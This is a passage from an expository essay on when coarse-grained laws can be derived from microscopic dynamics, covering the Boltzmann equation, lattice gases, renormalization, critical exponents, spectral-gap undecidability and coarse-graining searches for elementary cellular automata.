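The last condition is extremely restrictive. For spheres whose diameter is a ten-billionth of the width of the box, √(log|log ε|) is about 1.8, whereas α is several million for air in a box one metre wide. The theorems show that the fluid equations are the correct limit, but they therefore give no error bound for the air in a real room. Deng and colleagues expect the condition to be hard to relax with their methods.

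In *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), written soon after the second paper, the philosopher of physics Shan Gao accepts the mathematics but argues that it describes only a rescaled dilute gas, since the spheres fill a vanishing share of the space. He is right about this limit, and the proof does not apply to water, for example, which is not a dilute gas. Gao also argues that raising the collision rate eventually packs the spheres so densely that molecular chaos fails. This does not affect the theorems, because α grows so slowly that αε still goes to zero. Whether Hilbert's problem is solved depends on how broadly one reads "continua". Deng and colleagues claim a resolution only for a rarefied gas of hard spheres.

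Mathematicians have largely accepted the result in that form. The *Annals of Mathematics* has accepted the 2024 paper, and Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026. The citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) names the derivation of the Boltzmann equation "for rarefied gases". Bodineau and colleagues, who had proved several of the earlier results, call the 2024 paper a crucial advance but consider the direct passage from particles to dense fluids far from understood. According to Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, progress on that direct route has so far needed extra assumptions such as artificial random forcing. The derivation also remains an open problem for forces that act at any distance, which are more realistic than contact. For short-range forces, *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*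 (2026) builds on the hard-sphere method, aiming for the same long-time result.

### Lattice gases

Fluid behavior does not require realistic molecules. In 1986 the physicists Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau described a cellular automaton in which particles move on a grid where every site has six neighbours. Each particle moves one site per step, and each site holds at most one particle per direction. When two particles meet head-on, the pair turns by 60 degrees, left or right at random. When three meet at equal angles, all three turn by 60 degrees. Otherwise the particles pass through each other. When the flow is slow and the density nearly constant, the particles' average motion over many sites follows the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, once one rescales time to correct for an artifact of the grid.

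The three-particle rule removes an extra conserved quantity. Head-on collisions alone never change the difference between the numbers of particles moving forwards and backwards along each of the three grid axes. That gives three conserved differences, but momentum in a two-dimensional fluid has only two components. The extra conserved quantity would obey its own slow law, and the gas would not follow the usual fluid equations. A triple collision changes all three differences while still conserving mass and momentum, so the extra quantity is no longer conserved.

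Pomeau had earlier worked with Jean Hardy and Olivier de Pazzis on a square grid, where particles move in four directions and a head-on pair leaves at right angles. That model conserves mass and momentum too, but it does not produce ordinary fluid flow. The reason lies in how the grid's directions add up. Take the component of each unit grid direction along the flow, raise it to the second or fourth power, and sum over all directions:

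| Grid | Second powers, flow along a grid line | Second powers, flow at 45° | Fourth powers, flow along a grid line | Fourth powers, flow at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hexagonal | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Pressure depends on the second powers of the components of the particles' directions, so it pushes equally in all directions on both grids. The momentum that a flow carries along depends on the fourth powers, because transporting momentum involves two factors of the particle's direction, and the flow's effect on how many particles move each way adds two more at leading order. On the square grid, the momentum carried depends on the angle between the flow and the grid. Averaging over a larger block multiplies both sums by the same number, so this dependence never fades.

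The square grid also has too many conserved quantities. Particles that move horizontally stay in their row, and a head-on collision adds or removes them only in pairs with no net momentum. Each row's horizontal momentum therefore never changes. A stream along one row never drags its neighbours with it, whereas in a real fluid the motion would gradually spread to them.

The 1/√N rule limits how closely the hexagonal model agrees with the fluid equations. A block of 32 by 32 sites with two particles per site holds about 2,000 particles, and its average velocity fluctuates by about 1.3 percent of the particle speed. For a flow at a tenth of the particle speed, that is an error of about one eighth, so simulations need larger blocks or averages over many steps. Predicting the exact state of the gas is much harder than predicting its flow. In 1997 Cristopher Moore and Mats Nordahl showed that lattice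 gases of both kinds can imitate any logic circuit. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can find a lattice gas's detailed state much faster than simulating it, even with many processors in parallel.

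## Renormalization: which details fade at large scale, and the proved exceptions

The directions of a hexagonal grid disappear from the large-scale flow of a lattice gas, but the directions of a square grid do not. Renormalization is a general procedure for finding out which details fade in this way. The American physicist Kenneth Wilson developed it in the early 1970s, and Israeli and Goldenfeld later applied the idea to cellular automata. It has four steps:

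1. Group neighbouring parts into blocks.
2. Describe each block by a few quantities, and find the rule that these quantities obey once we average over everything else in the block.
3. Rescale distances, so that neighbouring blocks are one unit apart, as the original parts were.
4. Repeat, with the blocks as the new parts.

If each block is two units wide, one part of the description spans 1,024 units after ten rounds. Each round turns one rule into another, and physicists call the sequence of rules a *flow*. A *fixed point* is a rule that a round leaves unchanged. These rules usually give the probability of each arrangement of a system in thermal equilibrium, whereas the closed laws in the earlier sections predict how an aggregate changes over time.

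### The Ising chain

The Ising model is a simplified magnet in which each site holds a spin s of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to have the same value. In a one-dimensional chain, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁). The coupling K is the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature, so a cold chain has a large K.

Suppose we keep only every second spin. The spin s₂ affects the probability only through the factor exp(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)). Adding up the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)), which equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. We want to write this as a direct coupling between s₁ and s₃, in the form A exp(K′s₁s₃). That requires

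A e^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A e^(−K′) = 2.

Dividing one equation by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The constant A multiplies every arrangement equally and doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling, and we can apply the same formula again. Starting from K = 1:

| Distance between remaining spins | Coupling K | Chance that two neighbours among them agree |
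|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.013 | 51% |

Spins sixteen sites apart are almost independent, so the chain has no long-range order. The same happens for every finite K, although it can take many more rounds. When K is large, each round lowers K by about 0.35, so a chain with K = 10 needs 26 rounds to reach K = 1, which corresponds to a distance of about 67 million spins. If we looked at a thousand neighbouring spins in that chain, the chance of seeing any disagreement would be about two in a million. The sample would almost certainly look perfectly ordered, but we can calculate from the formula that the order fails at larger distances.

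The chain has two fixed points. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and at infinite K (zero temperature) they all point the same way. Every other starting value flows to K = 0.

In two dimensions, the calculation no longer gives back a system with only the original kind of coupling. Summing out every second spin of a square grid, in a checkerboard pattern, couples the four neighbours of each removed spin to each other. If K starts at 0.5, one round gives a coupling of 0.33 between nearest neighbours on the new grid, 0.17 between diagonal neighbours, and a new term of −0.05 that involves four spins at once. The next round produces still more terms. Physicists therefore have to track many couplings at once and usually drop the small ones, so most renormalization calculations are approximate.

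### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

The Ising model has long-range order at low temperatures in two or more dimensions. A magnet flows to the ordered fixed point below the critical temperature and to K = 0 above it. At the critical temperature, it flows to a third fixed point, where the pattern of spins looks statistically the same at every scale.

Any rule close to a fixed point is the fixed-point rule plus small deviations, and each round multiplies each deviation by a roughly constant factor. A parameter is *relevant* if its deviation grows, *irrelevant* if the deviation shrinks, and *marginal* if the deviation tends to a constant.

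For the three-dimensional Ising model, physicists know these factors well. If blocks double in width each round, a deviation grows by 2^(3 − Δ), where Δ is a number called the scaling dimension. Rychkov (2020), in *3D Ising Model*, lists the dimensions that matter most:

| Deviation | Δ | Factor per doubling | Factor after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 0.518 | 5.6 | about 30 million |
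| Temperature | 1.413 | 3.0 | about 60,000 |
| Most persistent irrelevant parameter | 3.830 | 0.56 | 0.003 |

A change to the interactions between atoms, such as an extra coupling between second neighbours, alters the irrelevant parameters and shifts the critical temperature. After ten doublings of the length scale, less than one percent of the irrelevant deviation is left, while a slight error in the temperature has grown by a factor of 60,000. Renormalization thus separates the few quantities a forecaster must measure accurately to predict large-scale behavior from the many that make almost no difference.

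### Critical exponents in fluids and magnets

Two systems that flow to the same fixed point share the same large-scale behavior near their critical points, whatever they are made of. This is *universality*. A fluid has a critical point, at a particular temperature and pressure, beyond which liquid and vapor are no longer distinct. Its density fluctuations there should match the spin fluctuations of a magnet, with high and low density corresponding to up and down spins. Experimenters have to tune exactly two quantities, temperature and pressure, to reach a fluid's critical point. Rychkov infers from this experimental fact that the Ising fixed point has only two relevant parameters.

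We can test universality with *critical exponents*, such as ν and η. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which fluctuations are noticeably related, and near the critical temperature T_c it grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν). At T_c itself, correlations in three dimensions fall off with distance r as 1/r^(1+η). If |T − T_c| shrinks a thousandfold, ξ should grow about 78-fold in any material of this class, which corresponds to ν ≈ 0.63. A simpler theory that ignores fluctuations predicts ν = 0.5 and η = 0.

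The most precise values come from *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024). The table compares them with results from a computer simulation cited in that paper and with the measurements that Rychkov collected. The digits in brackets are the uncertainty in the last digits.

| Method or material | ν | η |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, Chang and colleagues | 0.62997097(12) | 0.036297612(48) |
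| Simulation of the Ising model | 0.62998(5) | 0.036284(40) |
| Binary fluid, 1989 | 0.628(8) | 0.0300(15) |
| Binary fluid, 2009 | 0.629(3) | 0.032(13) |
| Binary mixture, 1994 | 0.623(13) | 0.039(4) |
| Liquid and vapor, 2000 | 0.62(3) | |
| Liquid and vapor, 1998 | | 0.042(6) |
| Antiferromagnet, 1987 | 0.64(1) | |

All the measured values of ν lie within about one stated error of the calculation, and they clearly exclude 0.5. The evidence for η is weaker. Three of the four measurements agree with the calculated value, but the 1989 result is about four stated errors too low. Its error was probably underestimated, since the other experiments do not support a lower value. The experiments check only about two digits, so the remaining digits can only be checked by comparing calculations with each other. Rychkov calls the agreement reasonable and the experimental accuracy "not amazing".

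Chang and colleagues got their values from the *conformal bootstrap*, which uses no renormalization flow and no information about atoms or lattices. The method assumes that the critical state has a symmetry that includes changes of scale, that up and down are interchangeable, and that only two relevant parameters exist. It then checks whether a trial pair of exponents allows all the correlations to be mutually consistent. The pairs that pass form a tiny region. By including correlations of the stress tensor, which describes energy and momentum, Chang and colleagues made this region 40 to 50 times smaller than the previous one.

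Their error bounds are rigorous if the assumptions hold, but nobody has proved that the lattice Ising model satisfies them. Even an exact calculation of the exponents would leave that question "widely open", according to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022). The case for universality in three dimensions therefore rests on agreement between methods and experiments, which is strong evidence but not proof.

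Universality also leaves out much that a forecaster might want to know. Water has its critical point at 374 °C and carbon dioxide at 31 °C, and neither temperature can be calculated from the exponents. The details of the molecules determine where the transition occurs, even though they have almost no effect on its shape.

### A computation built into a material

In each case so far, we could work out where the flow ends. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no single method can do this for every material, even when we know its interactions exactly.

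They studied square grids of identical quantum spins in which only neighbors interact. The *spectral gap* is the energy difference between the lowest-energy state, or ground state, and the next state up. It determines much of a material's behavior at low temperatures. In a material with a gap, correlations extend only over short distances. In a gapless material, the energy levels above the ground state form a continuum as the grid grows, and correlations can reach across the whole sample, as they do at a critical point.

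For each whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues constructed a material that has a gap of at least 1 if a universal computer eventually halts on input n, and is gapless if it runs forever. An algorithm that could find the gap of any material would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. The construction has five parts:

- **Input.** All the materials use the same number of interaction strengths, so the program cannot be stored by adding more of them. The digits of n are instead the binary digits of a number φ that enters the interactions. A quantum algorithm called phase estimation reads the digits back.
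- **History.** The computer does not run in time. Following an idea of Richard Feynman, the interactions are chosen so that the ground state contains every step of the computation at once, in superposition.
- **Penalty.** The halting state carries extra energy, which raises the ground-state energy if the program halts. For a computation of T steps, the increase is only about 1/T². One computer spread across the whole sample would therefore make a vanishing difference as the sample grew.
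- **Amplification.** A second layer of the material acts as a set of tiles that fit together only in a pattern of nested squares, with sides of roughly 4, 16, 64 and so on. A copy of the computer sits along one edge of each square. If the program halts, all squares large enough to contain the computation add their small penalty, and the total grows with the area of the sample. If it never halts, the total energy stays negative.
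- **Switch.** Each site can also take an alternative state, and a grid with every site in this state has zero energy. If the computing layer has positive energy, the alternative wins, and the next state is at least 1 higher. If it has negative energy, the material behaves like a known gapless system attached to the computing layer.

A small sample of a material whose program halts looks gapless, because none of its squares has room for the whole computation. At some larger size, a gap of about 1 suddenly appears. The Ising chain with K = 10 also looks different in small and large samples, but we can calculate the distance at which its order fails. For these materials, no algorithm can determine for every n whether there is a threshold size, or calculate in advance how large a sample would settle the question. So no method of extrapolating from finite samples can always succeed.

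*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) showed that similar constructions exist for a single line of spins. No tiles can force a non-repeating pattern along a line, so the construction uses markers that divide the line into segments. If the program halts, the lowest-energy arrangement has segments exactly long enough for it to do so. In this version, halting makes the chain gapless.

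### Phase diagrams and renormalization flows

A *phase diagram* shows which phase a material is in at each value of a quantity such as pressure or magnetic field. The 2015 result concerned isolated values of φ, which one would never hit exactly by turning a dial. *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (Bausch, Cubitt and Watson, 2021) extended the result to intervals of φ.

In their material, the computer's input depends on which two successive powers of ½ φ lies between. If the program runs forever on input 3, for example, every φ from 0.125 up to 0.1875 gives a gapped phase. If it halts, the material is gapless over an interval that also starts at 0.125 but may be shorter. The phase estimation is now only approximate, and a second set of tiles calculates an energy correction for its errors. A small error in φ usually makes no difference, but no algorithm can draw the whole phase diagram. However,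 the undecidability concerns the infinite list of intervals, and the intervals for all inputs from 20 upwards lie below φ = 0.000002.

*Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) constructs a renormalization procedure for the 2015 material. Each round merges two-by-two blocks of sites and keeps only some of their states. The paper proves that an efficient algorithm can carry out every round and that the procedure preserves whether the material has a gap. The flow always ends at one of two fixed points. One has a gap and resembles an Ising model in a magnetic field, and the other resembles a known gapless magnet. Although every round can be computed, no algorithm can determine in every case which fixed point the flow reaches.

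One parameter of the flow shows why. If the program never halts, then past some early rounds this parameter equals −2^k at round k. If the program halts, the parameter follows the same sequence up to some round h, then gains a positive term that grows at least in proportion to 4^(k−h). The 2^k term grows with the side of a block and the 4^k term with its area, so the positive term eventually outweighs the negative one. If the positive term equals 4^(k−h) and h = 20, the parameter changes sign only around round 40, when a block is about a trillion sites wide. If a program halts, we can find h by running it until it stops. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether such a round exists, and no computable formula gives an upper limit on how late it can come.

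Some renormalization flows are chaotic, and in those, more precise starting data extend the forecast. In the flows of Watson and colleagues, however, two nearby materials can stay close for a very long time and then separate abruptly, and no general method can predict whether they will, even from exact starting data. Moore's two digit-shifting systems differ from each other in much the same way.

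### Objections to the exceptions

Cubitt and colleagues call these materials "highly artificial". Each site needs a very large number of possible states, and nobody has shown undecidability for a material found in nature. This is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary magnet or fluid encodes a computation. But there is still no general method, so a physicist who claims that some detail fades needs an argument specific to the material or its class. Such arguments often exist. For example, physicists have completely solved the gap problem for one of the simplest classes of spin chain.

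The proofs also assume infinitely large systems. As with finite automata, the answer for a finite sample is always computable in principle, so no real piece of matter has an undecidable gap. But the computation soon becomes impractical as the sample grows, so physicists usually simulate small samples and extrapolate. The undecidability results show that there is no general guarantee that the extrapolation is correct.

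The difficulty also arises outside artificial models, as in the kagome antiferromagnet, a magnet on a grid of triangles that meet at their corners. A large simulation in 2011 gave strong evidence for a spectral gap, but simulations published in 2017 found signs that there was none. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) describe the question as still open in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*. Nobody has shown that this magnet's gap is undecidable, and it may just be hard to calculate.

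Xu and colleagues also prove that the undecidability does not depend on the sample having edges. They define the gap by the energy cost of local changes inside an infinite material, and it is still undecidable whether this gap is positive. They did find an algorithm that gives upper bounds on the gap. It tests whether a gap of a given size is consistent with the interactions in a finite region, and each failure rules out that size for the whole infinite material. For the kagome magnet, regions of up to 45 sites gave an upper bound of 0.94 times the interaction strength, although the calculation did not account for rounding errors. The bounds get arbitrarily close to the true gap as the regions grow, but there is no general way to know how close they are at any stage, so a forecaster can rule out a large gap but cannot in general confirm that a small one exists.

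The most serious objection is that real interactions never exactly match the specified ones. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, proved that an arbitrarily small change can remove the undecidability from the one-dimensional construction. In that construction, each marker raises the energy by ½, and its segment lowers it by almost the same amount. The small difference determines whether the chain is gapless. For a segment of w sites, this difference is at most 2^(−2^w) in the units of the construction, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for six sites.

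Now suppose each marker raises the energy by ½ + ε, where ε is, say, 10⁻¹². For segments of six or more sites, the extra energy exceeds the remainder, so a program that needs that much room no longer affects the gap. Checking chains of up to six sites is then enough to tell whether the chain has a gap. By comparison, a fluid whose temperature is one part in a thousand from critical still has correlations over dozens of molecular diameters.

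The result of Castilla-Castellano and Lucia covers only one family of chains and one kind of change, which raises the energy of the markers. A real chain would have small errors in all its interactions and would probably include a shift of this kind, so I do not expect the one-dimensional construction to work in practice. The intervals that Bausch and colleagues found protect against errors in φ, but not necessarily against errors in the other interactions. Xu and colleagues report that arbitrarily small changes also destroy the undecidability in their own construction. Nobody knows whether any family of materials remains undecidable under all sufficiently small changes to its interactions.

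## Exhaustive searches for simpler descriptions of cellular automata

No general method can identify which details of a material fade at large scale, but if a family of systems is small enough, one can try every coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld did this for the 256 elementary cellular automata in 2004 and published the full method in 2006. They looked for strictly closed laws, for which coarse-graining and time evolution commute for every starting row. They didn't look for approximate laws, because discrete rules contain no small quantity on which to base an approximation.

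### How the search works

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N neighbouring cells and let one coarse step stand for N steps of the original rule. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a block's state after N steps depends only on itself and the two blocks beside it. The coarse rule therefore also involves only nearest neighbours. For each rule and block size, the search had three steps:

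1. Run the rule for N steps on every possible strip of 3N cells, and record what the middle block becomes.
2. Choose a projection P, which gives each of the 2^N possible blocks a coarse color.
3. Check that strips with the same three coarse colors always produce middle blocks of the same coarse color. If they do, the results are the table of the coarse rule. A single conflict rules P out.

With two coarse colors, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 projections for blocks of N cells, not counting the two that give every block the same color. That is 14 for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 4.3 billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked all the projections for blocks of up to four cells.

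They also ran a search that allowed the coarse rule to have many colors. It starts by merging two blocks into one color, then merges more blocks wherever step 3 finds a conflict, until no conflicts remain. The attempt fails if all the blocks end up as one color. Trying every possible starting pair will find a valid projection if one exists at that block size, and there are only 2,016 pairs for blocks of six cells.

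### From rule 146 to rule 128

Under rule 146, a cell is 1 at the next step if it and its neighbors are 001, 100 or 111, and 0 otherwise. The rule produces random-looking patterns and belongs to class 3. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and colored a block black if all three cells were 1, and white otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128 exactly, with one coarse step for every three steps of rule 146.

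We can check this by finding which five cells produce three 1s in a row. The five cells contain three overlapping triples, each of which must be 001, 100 or 111. If the first triple is 001, the next begins with 01, and no allowed triple does. If the first is 100, the next must be 001, and the one after that begins with 01. The first triple must therefore be 111, as must the other two. This means three 1s can come only from five 1s, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are 111 at the start, which is rule 128.

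With the coarse rule, as with rule 128 itself, we can estimate when a solid black stretch will disappear by halving its length, whatever the random-looking pattern around it does. But this estimate covers very little of what happens from a typical start. In a random row, one block in eight is black. The share falls to 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. The coarse picture is soon almost entirely white, while rule 146 continues to produce a complicated pattern that the coarse rule leaves out.

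Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can drop. Detail is *irrelevant* if blocks that differ only in that detail have the same effect on the original automaton's later states. For rule 146, two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells are interchangeable with two others, and merging them leaves a rule with 62 colors. With blocks of eleven cells, merging can eliminate 652 of the 2,048 blocks. Detail is *relevant* if changing it alters the detailed future but not the coarse one. In rule 146, for example, many changes to a white block have effects that spread without limit but leave the coarse picture the same.

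"Relevant" and "irrelevant" have somewhat different meanings here than in renormalization, where a relevant parameter is one that affects the large-scale behavior. In automata, dropping irrelevant detail saves some computation, but the coarse rule keeps every long-run behavior of the original and is just as complex. Only a projection that drops relevant detail can turn a class 3 rule into a class 1 rule.

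### The 240 successes

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. They found none for the other sixteen, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from them by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 are class 3, but rule 154 is class 2, so the failures don't correspond to apparent complexity. In their map of which elementary rules reduce to which, no rule reduced to a more complex one.

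Some coarse rules are more informative than the one for rule 146. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. With blocks of two, the number of cars in each block follows its own three-color law, which tracks empty road, jams and flowing traffic. For larger blocks, the number of cars is not enough. Blocks of ten can hold only 11 different numbers of cars but need 21 colors, which is still far fewer than the 1,024 possible blocks.

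Rule 150, which keeps the parity of a ring constant, also reduces to itself. If we replace each pair of cells with its parity, the parities follow rule 150, taking one step for every two of the original. Repeating this ten times shows that the parity of a block of 1,024 cells after 1,024 steps depends only on the present parities of that block and its two neighbours. The coarse version looks as random as the original, but the forecast is exact and takes almost no computation. Seven other elementary rules that add cells modulo 2 also reduce to themselves.

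*Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (Costa and de Melo, 2019) extends the construction to automata that resemble lattice gases, where it is easier to build in conserved quantities and reversible motion.

### Why so many rules have coarse descriptions

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid two-color projection for about a third of the elementary rules using blocks of two cells. An elementary rule with this block size is equivalent to an automaton with four colors, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ of those. When they picked four-color automata at random, they found such a projection for only about one in 1.6 × 10⁷.

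A short calculation reproduces the rarity among random automata. Suppose P singles out one of the four colors, as the projection for rule 146 does with "all black". P then sorts the 64 possible neighborhoods into eight groups, with 1, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 and 27 members. For P to work, all outputs within a group must have the same coarse color. For the group of 27, the chance of this is about 0.75²⁷, or 1 in 2,400. Multiplying the chances for all eight groups, and allowing four choices for the color singled out, gives a chance of about 1 in 1.7 × 10⁷. Projections that split the colors into two pairs are far less likely to work.

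Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to the short description of large-scale rules. The rule table takes 128 bits for blocks of two (64 entries of two bits each) and 16,384 bits for blocks of four. In both cases, a short program can compute the whole table from the eight bits of the elementary rule. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a table is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Divided by the length of the table, it falls toward zero as the blocks grow, so the tables contain many regularities that a projection can use.

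The short description is a fact, but the link from there to the existence of a projection is a conjecture, which Israeli and Goldenfeld said they could not prove. They supported it with two numerical experiments:

- **Missing patterns.** They took 10,000 random automata for each combination of block size and number of colors, and asked whether some block pattern can never appear after the first few steps. The share of automata with such a pattern approached one as blocks grew. When they plotted it against a rescaled complexity of the block rule, the results for different numbers of colors fell on a single curve.
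- **Random rules with short descriptions.** They generated rule tables from a limited number of random bits and searched for two-color projections. Again the success rate rose toward one as the complexity fell, even when they required P to give each color to half of the states. Many of the rules that succeeded behaved in complex ways.

They concluded that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. The first experiment supports this only for a very weak kind of description, because a missing pattern always gives a reduction to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. The second experiment is better evidence, but its tables were randomly generated rather than taken from the block versions of actual automata.

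They also suspected that more computing power would resolve the sixteen failures. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) treats these rules as admitting no computational reduction at all, a stronger claim than Israeli and Goldenfeld made. However, missing patterns cannot provide a reduction for any of the sixteen. In each of them, flipping one particular outer neighbour (the left one for rules 30 and 45, the right one for 106 and 154) always flips the result. We can therefore construct a row that leads to any given pattern by choosing two adjacent cells freely and solving for the others one at a time. Every pattern remains possible forever, so these rules never reduce to rule 0, however large the blocks. Rule 150 has the same property and still reduces to itself, so this doesn't show that the sixteen are irreducible. Any coarse descriptions they have must be more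 informative than rule 0.

### Rule 110 and trivial reductions

The claim that attracted the most attention was that an irreducible automaton can have a predictable coarse description. The main example is rule 110, which is universal. No row of cells produces the pattern 01010 under rule 110, so it can appear only in the initial row. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of five, colored each block 1 if it was 01010 and 0 otherwise, and got rule 0.

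This satisfies the commuting condition, but it predicts only that a pattern that cannot occur will not occur. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial and note that any irreversible system has such patterns. Their other coarse versions of rule 110 drop only irrelevant detail. With blocks of twelve cells, they eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 states, but the resulting rule can still carry out any computation and is no more predictable than rule 110. The objection of triviality also applies to some of the 240 successes, since a reduction to rule 0 counts as a success.

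Rosas and colleagues give a similar example, contrasting rule 150 with rule 60, under which each cell becomes the parity of itself and one neighbour. On a ring, each cell therefore affects the new values of exactly two cells, so the number of 1s is even from the first step on, whatever the starting state. The parity of that number is perfectly predictable but carries no information, because it is always the same.

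Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for better cases, and in 2004 they constructed an automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits rule 128. Keeping only the digits gives rule 128, which is predictable and not trivial. But the digits never interact with the letters, so this is two automata side by side, and the coarse description ignores the irreducible one, rule 110.

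The universal automaton of Albert and Culik, which has 14 colors, is less artificial. Its design leaves part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting each cell keep its value. With blocks of two cells, the automaton then reduces to a four-color rule in which nothing ever changes. The coarse colors identify three kinds of persistent structure in the original, so the rule gives true information about a system that can carry out any computation, but only that certain structures stay where they are. The other universal automata they tried reduced only to rules that, like rule 0, go blank in one step.

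The searches prove that irreducible detail and a simple coarse law can coexist, but they found no universal automaton with a simple law for something that the computation changes in an interesting way. Rule 146 comes closer, but nobody has proved it irreducible. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney used mutual information to judge which coarse-grainings identify real structure. This is a sensible addition because the commuting condition alone accepts reductions to rule 0.

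### Searches with larger blocks

Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, developed a faster method that merges the states of the block rule as far as possible, without fixing the coarse rule in advance. They reached blocks of seven and found that the ratio of rules with a coarse description to rules without one rises strongly with block size. Their follow-up paper is titled *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (Dzwinel and Magiera, 2015), but Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, cite it and still list the sixteen rules as an open question. Nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any block size.

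Song and Grochow searched more specifically for every pair of elementary rules in which one reduces to the other. For blocks of seven there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections, too many to check individually. Their algorithm assigns coarse colors one block at a time and abandons a line of search as soon as it reaches a contradiction.

For example, suppose we want to reduce rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two, and we try P(00) = 0 and P(01) = 1. Under rule 196, the strip 00 01 00 still has 01 in the middle after two steps, so the coarse color should be 1. But rule 192 turns 0, 1, 0 into 0. All four projections that begin with these two choices are therefore wrong, so the algorithm skips them. Other choices determine the color of another block, which the algorithm fills in immediately. For blocks of four, this took about 80 million comparisons, compared with 16.7 billion for the exhaustive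 method.

On an ordinary laptop, Song and Grochow found 56 transitions that need blocks of five or six. Blocks of seven added none.

| Coarse rule | What it does | New transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 255 | Makes every cell the same after one step | 32 |
| 204 | Leaves every cell unchanged | 12 |
| 51 | Flips every cell at each step | 4 |
| 170 or 240 | Moves the whole row one cell sideways | 4 |
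| 128 or 254 | Shrinks solid stretches of one color | 4 |

More than half of the new transitions are trivial, including the one from rule 110 to rule 0 that Israeli and Goldenfeld already knew about. The rest all lead to very simple rules.

With two coarse colors, 54 elementary rules have no coarse description at block sizes up to four, and 20 have none at block sizes up to seven. These 20 are the sixteen known failures plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. Song and Grochow presume that the last four have coarse descriptions at larger block sizes. These rules may instead need more than two colors, which Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed but this search did not. The search found no new transitions at block size seven, which is weak evidence that the map is complete, because a single block size could lack new transitions by chance.

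### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram holds that many irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, meaning features that take less work to predict than the system as a whole. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, he calls this "superficial reducibility". In their example from rule 110, many blocks of N cells can no longer occur after the first N steps, so a simulation can use a smaller table. With blocks of 21 cells, the table is about 3 percent of its original size, which speeds up the simulation but does not replace it.

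Israeli and Goldenfeld suggested that the word "superficial" would be wrong if the share of impossible blocks approached 100 percent as blocks grow. The share does approach 100 percent, because a possible block cannot contain 01010 anywhere, and the fraction of blocks without 01010 shrinks exponentially with block length. But the same is true of any rule with even one impossible pattern, so the test does not distinguish deep reducibility from superficial reducibility.

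A presentation published by Wolfram Science compared Israeli and Goldenfeld's map with Wolfram's own map of which rules can emulate which. It concluded that the method is sometimes useful but, contrary to *New Scientist*'s claim, does not overcome unpredictability. It added that the results for larger blocks are themselves irreducible, so they can be found only by exhaustive search.

The later evidence partly supports this. Song and Grochow saw no pattern in which projections work, and they ask whether finding a working projection is among the hardest problems in a class called NEXP, which would probably make some brute-force search unavoidable. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) notes that for many automata, no algorithm can derive the large-scale properties from the rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld would reply that the search need not be blind. In their experiments, success rates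 rose sharply around a block size that they could estimate from the number of colors, which narrows the search, although this too depends on the unproven conjecture. Once found, a projection works for every starting row and for all time, so the search is needed only once.

### What irreducibility rules out

The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi made a more general argument in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022). He went through the main ways of making computational irreducibility precise and argued that each of them blocks prediction only in an extreme sense:

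- If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it excludes a single algorithm that works for all cases. Several algorithms could still each handle a broad range of cases.
- If it means that no other method has a lower growth rate of computing time, it applies only in the limit of long times. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of counting bacteria that double every generation. A method that adds one for every bacterium eventually loses badly to a slow method of doubling, but it needs fewer operations for the first ten generations.
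- If it means that exact prediction is intractable, approximate answers may still be quick to find, as they are for many scheduling and routing problems.

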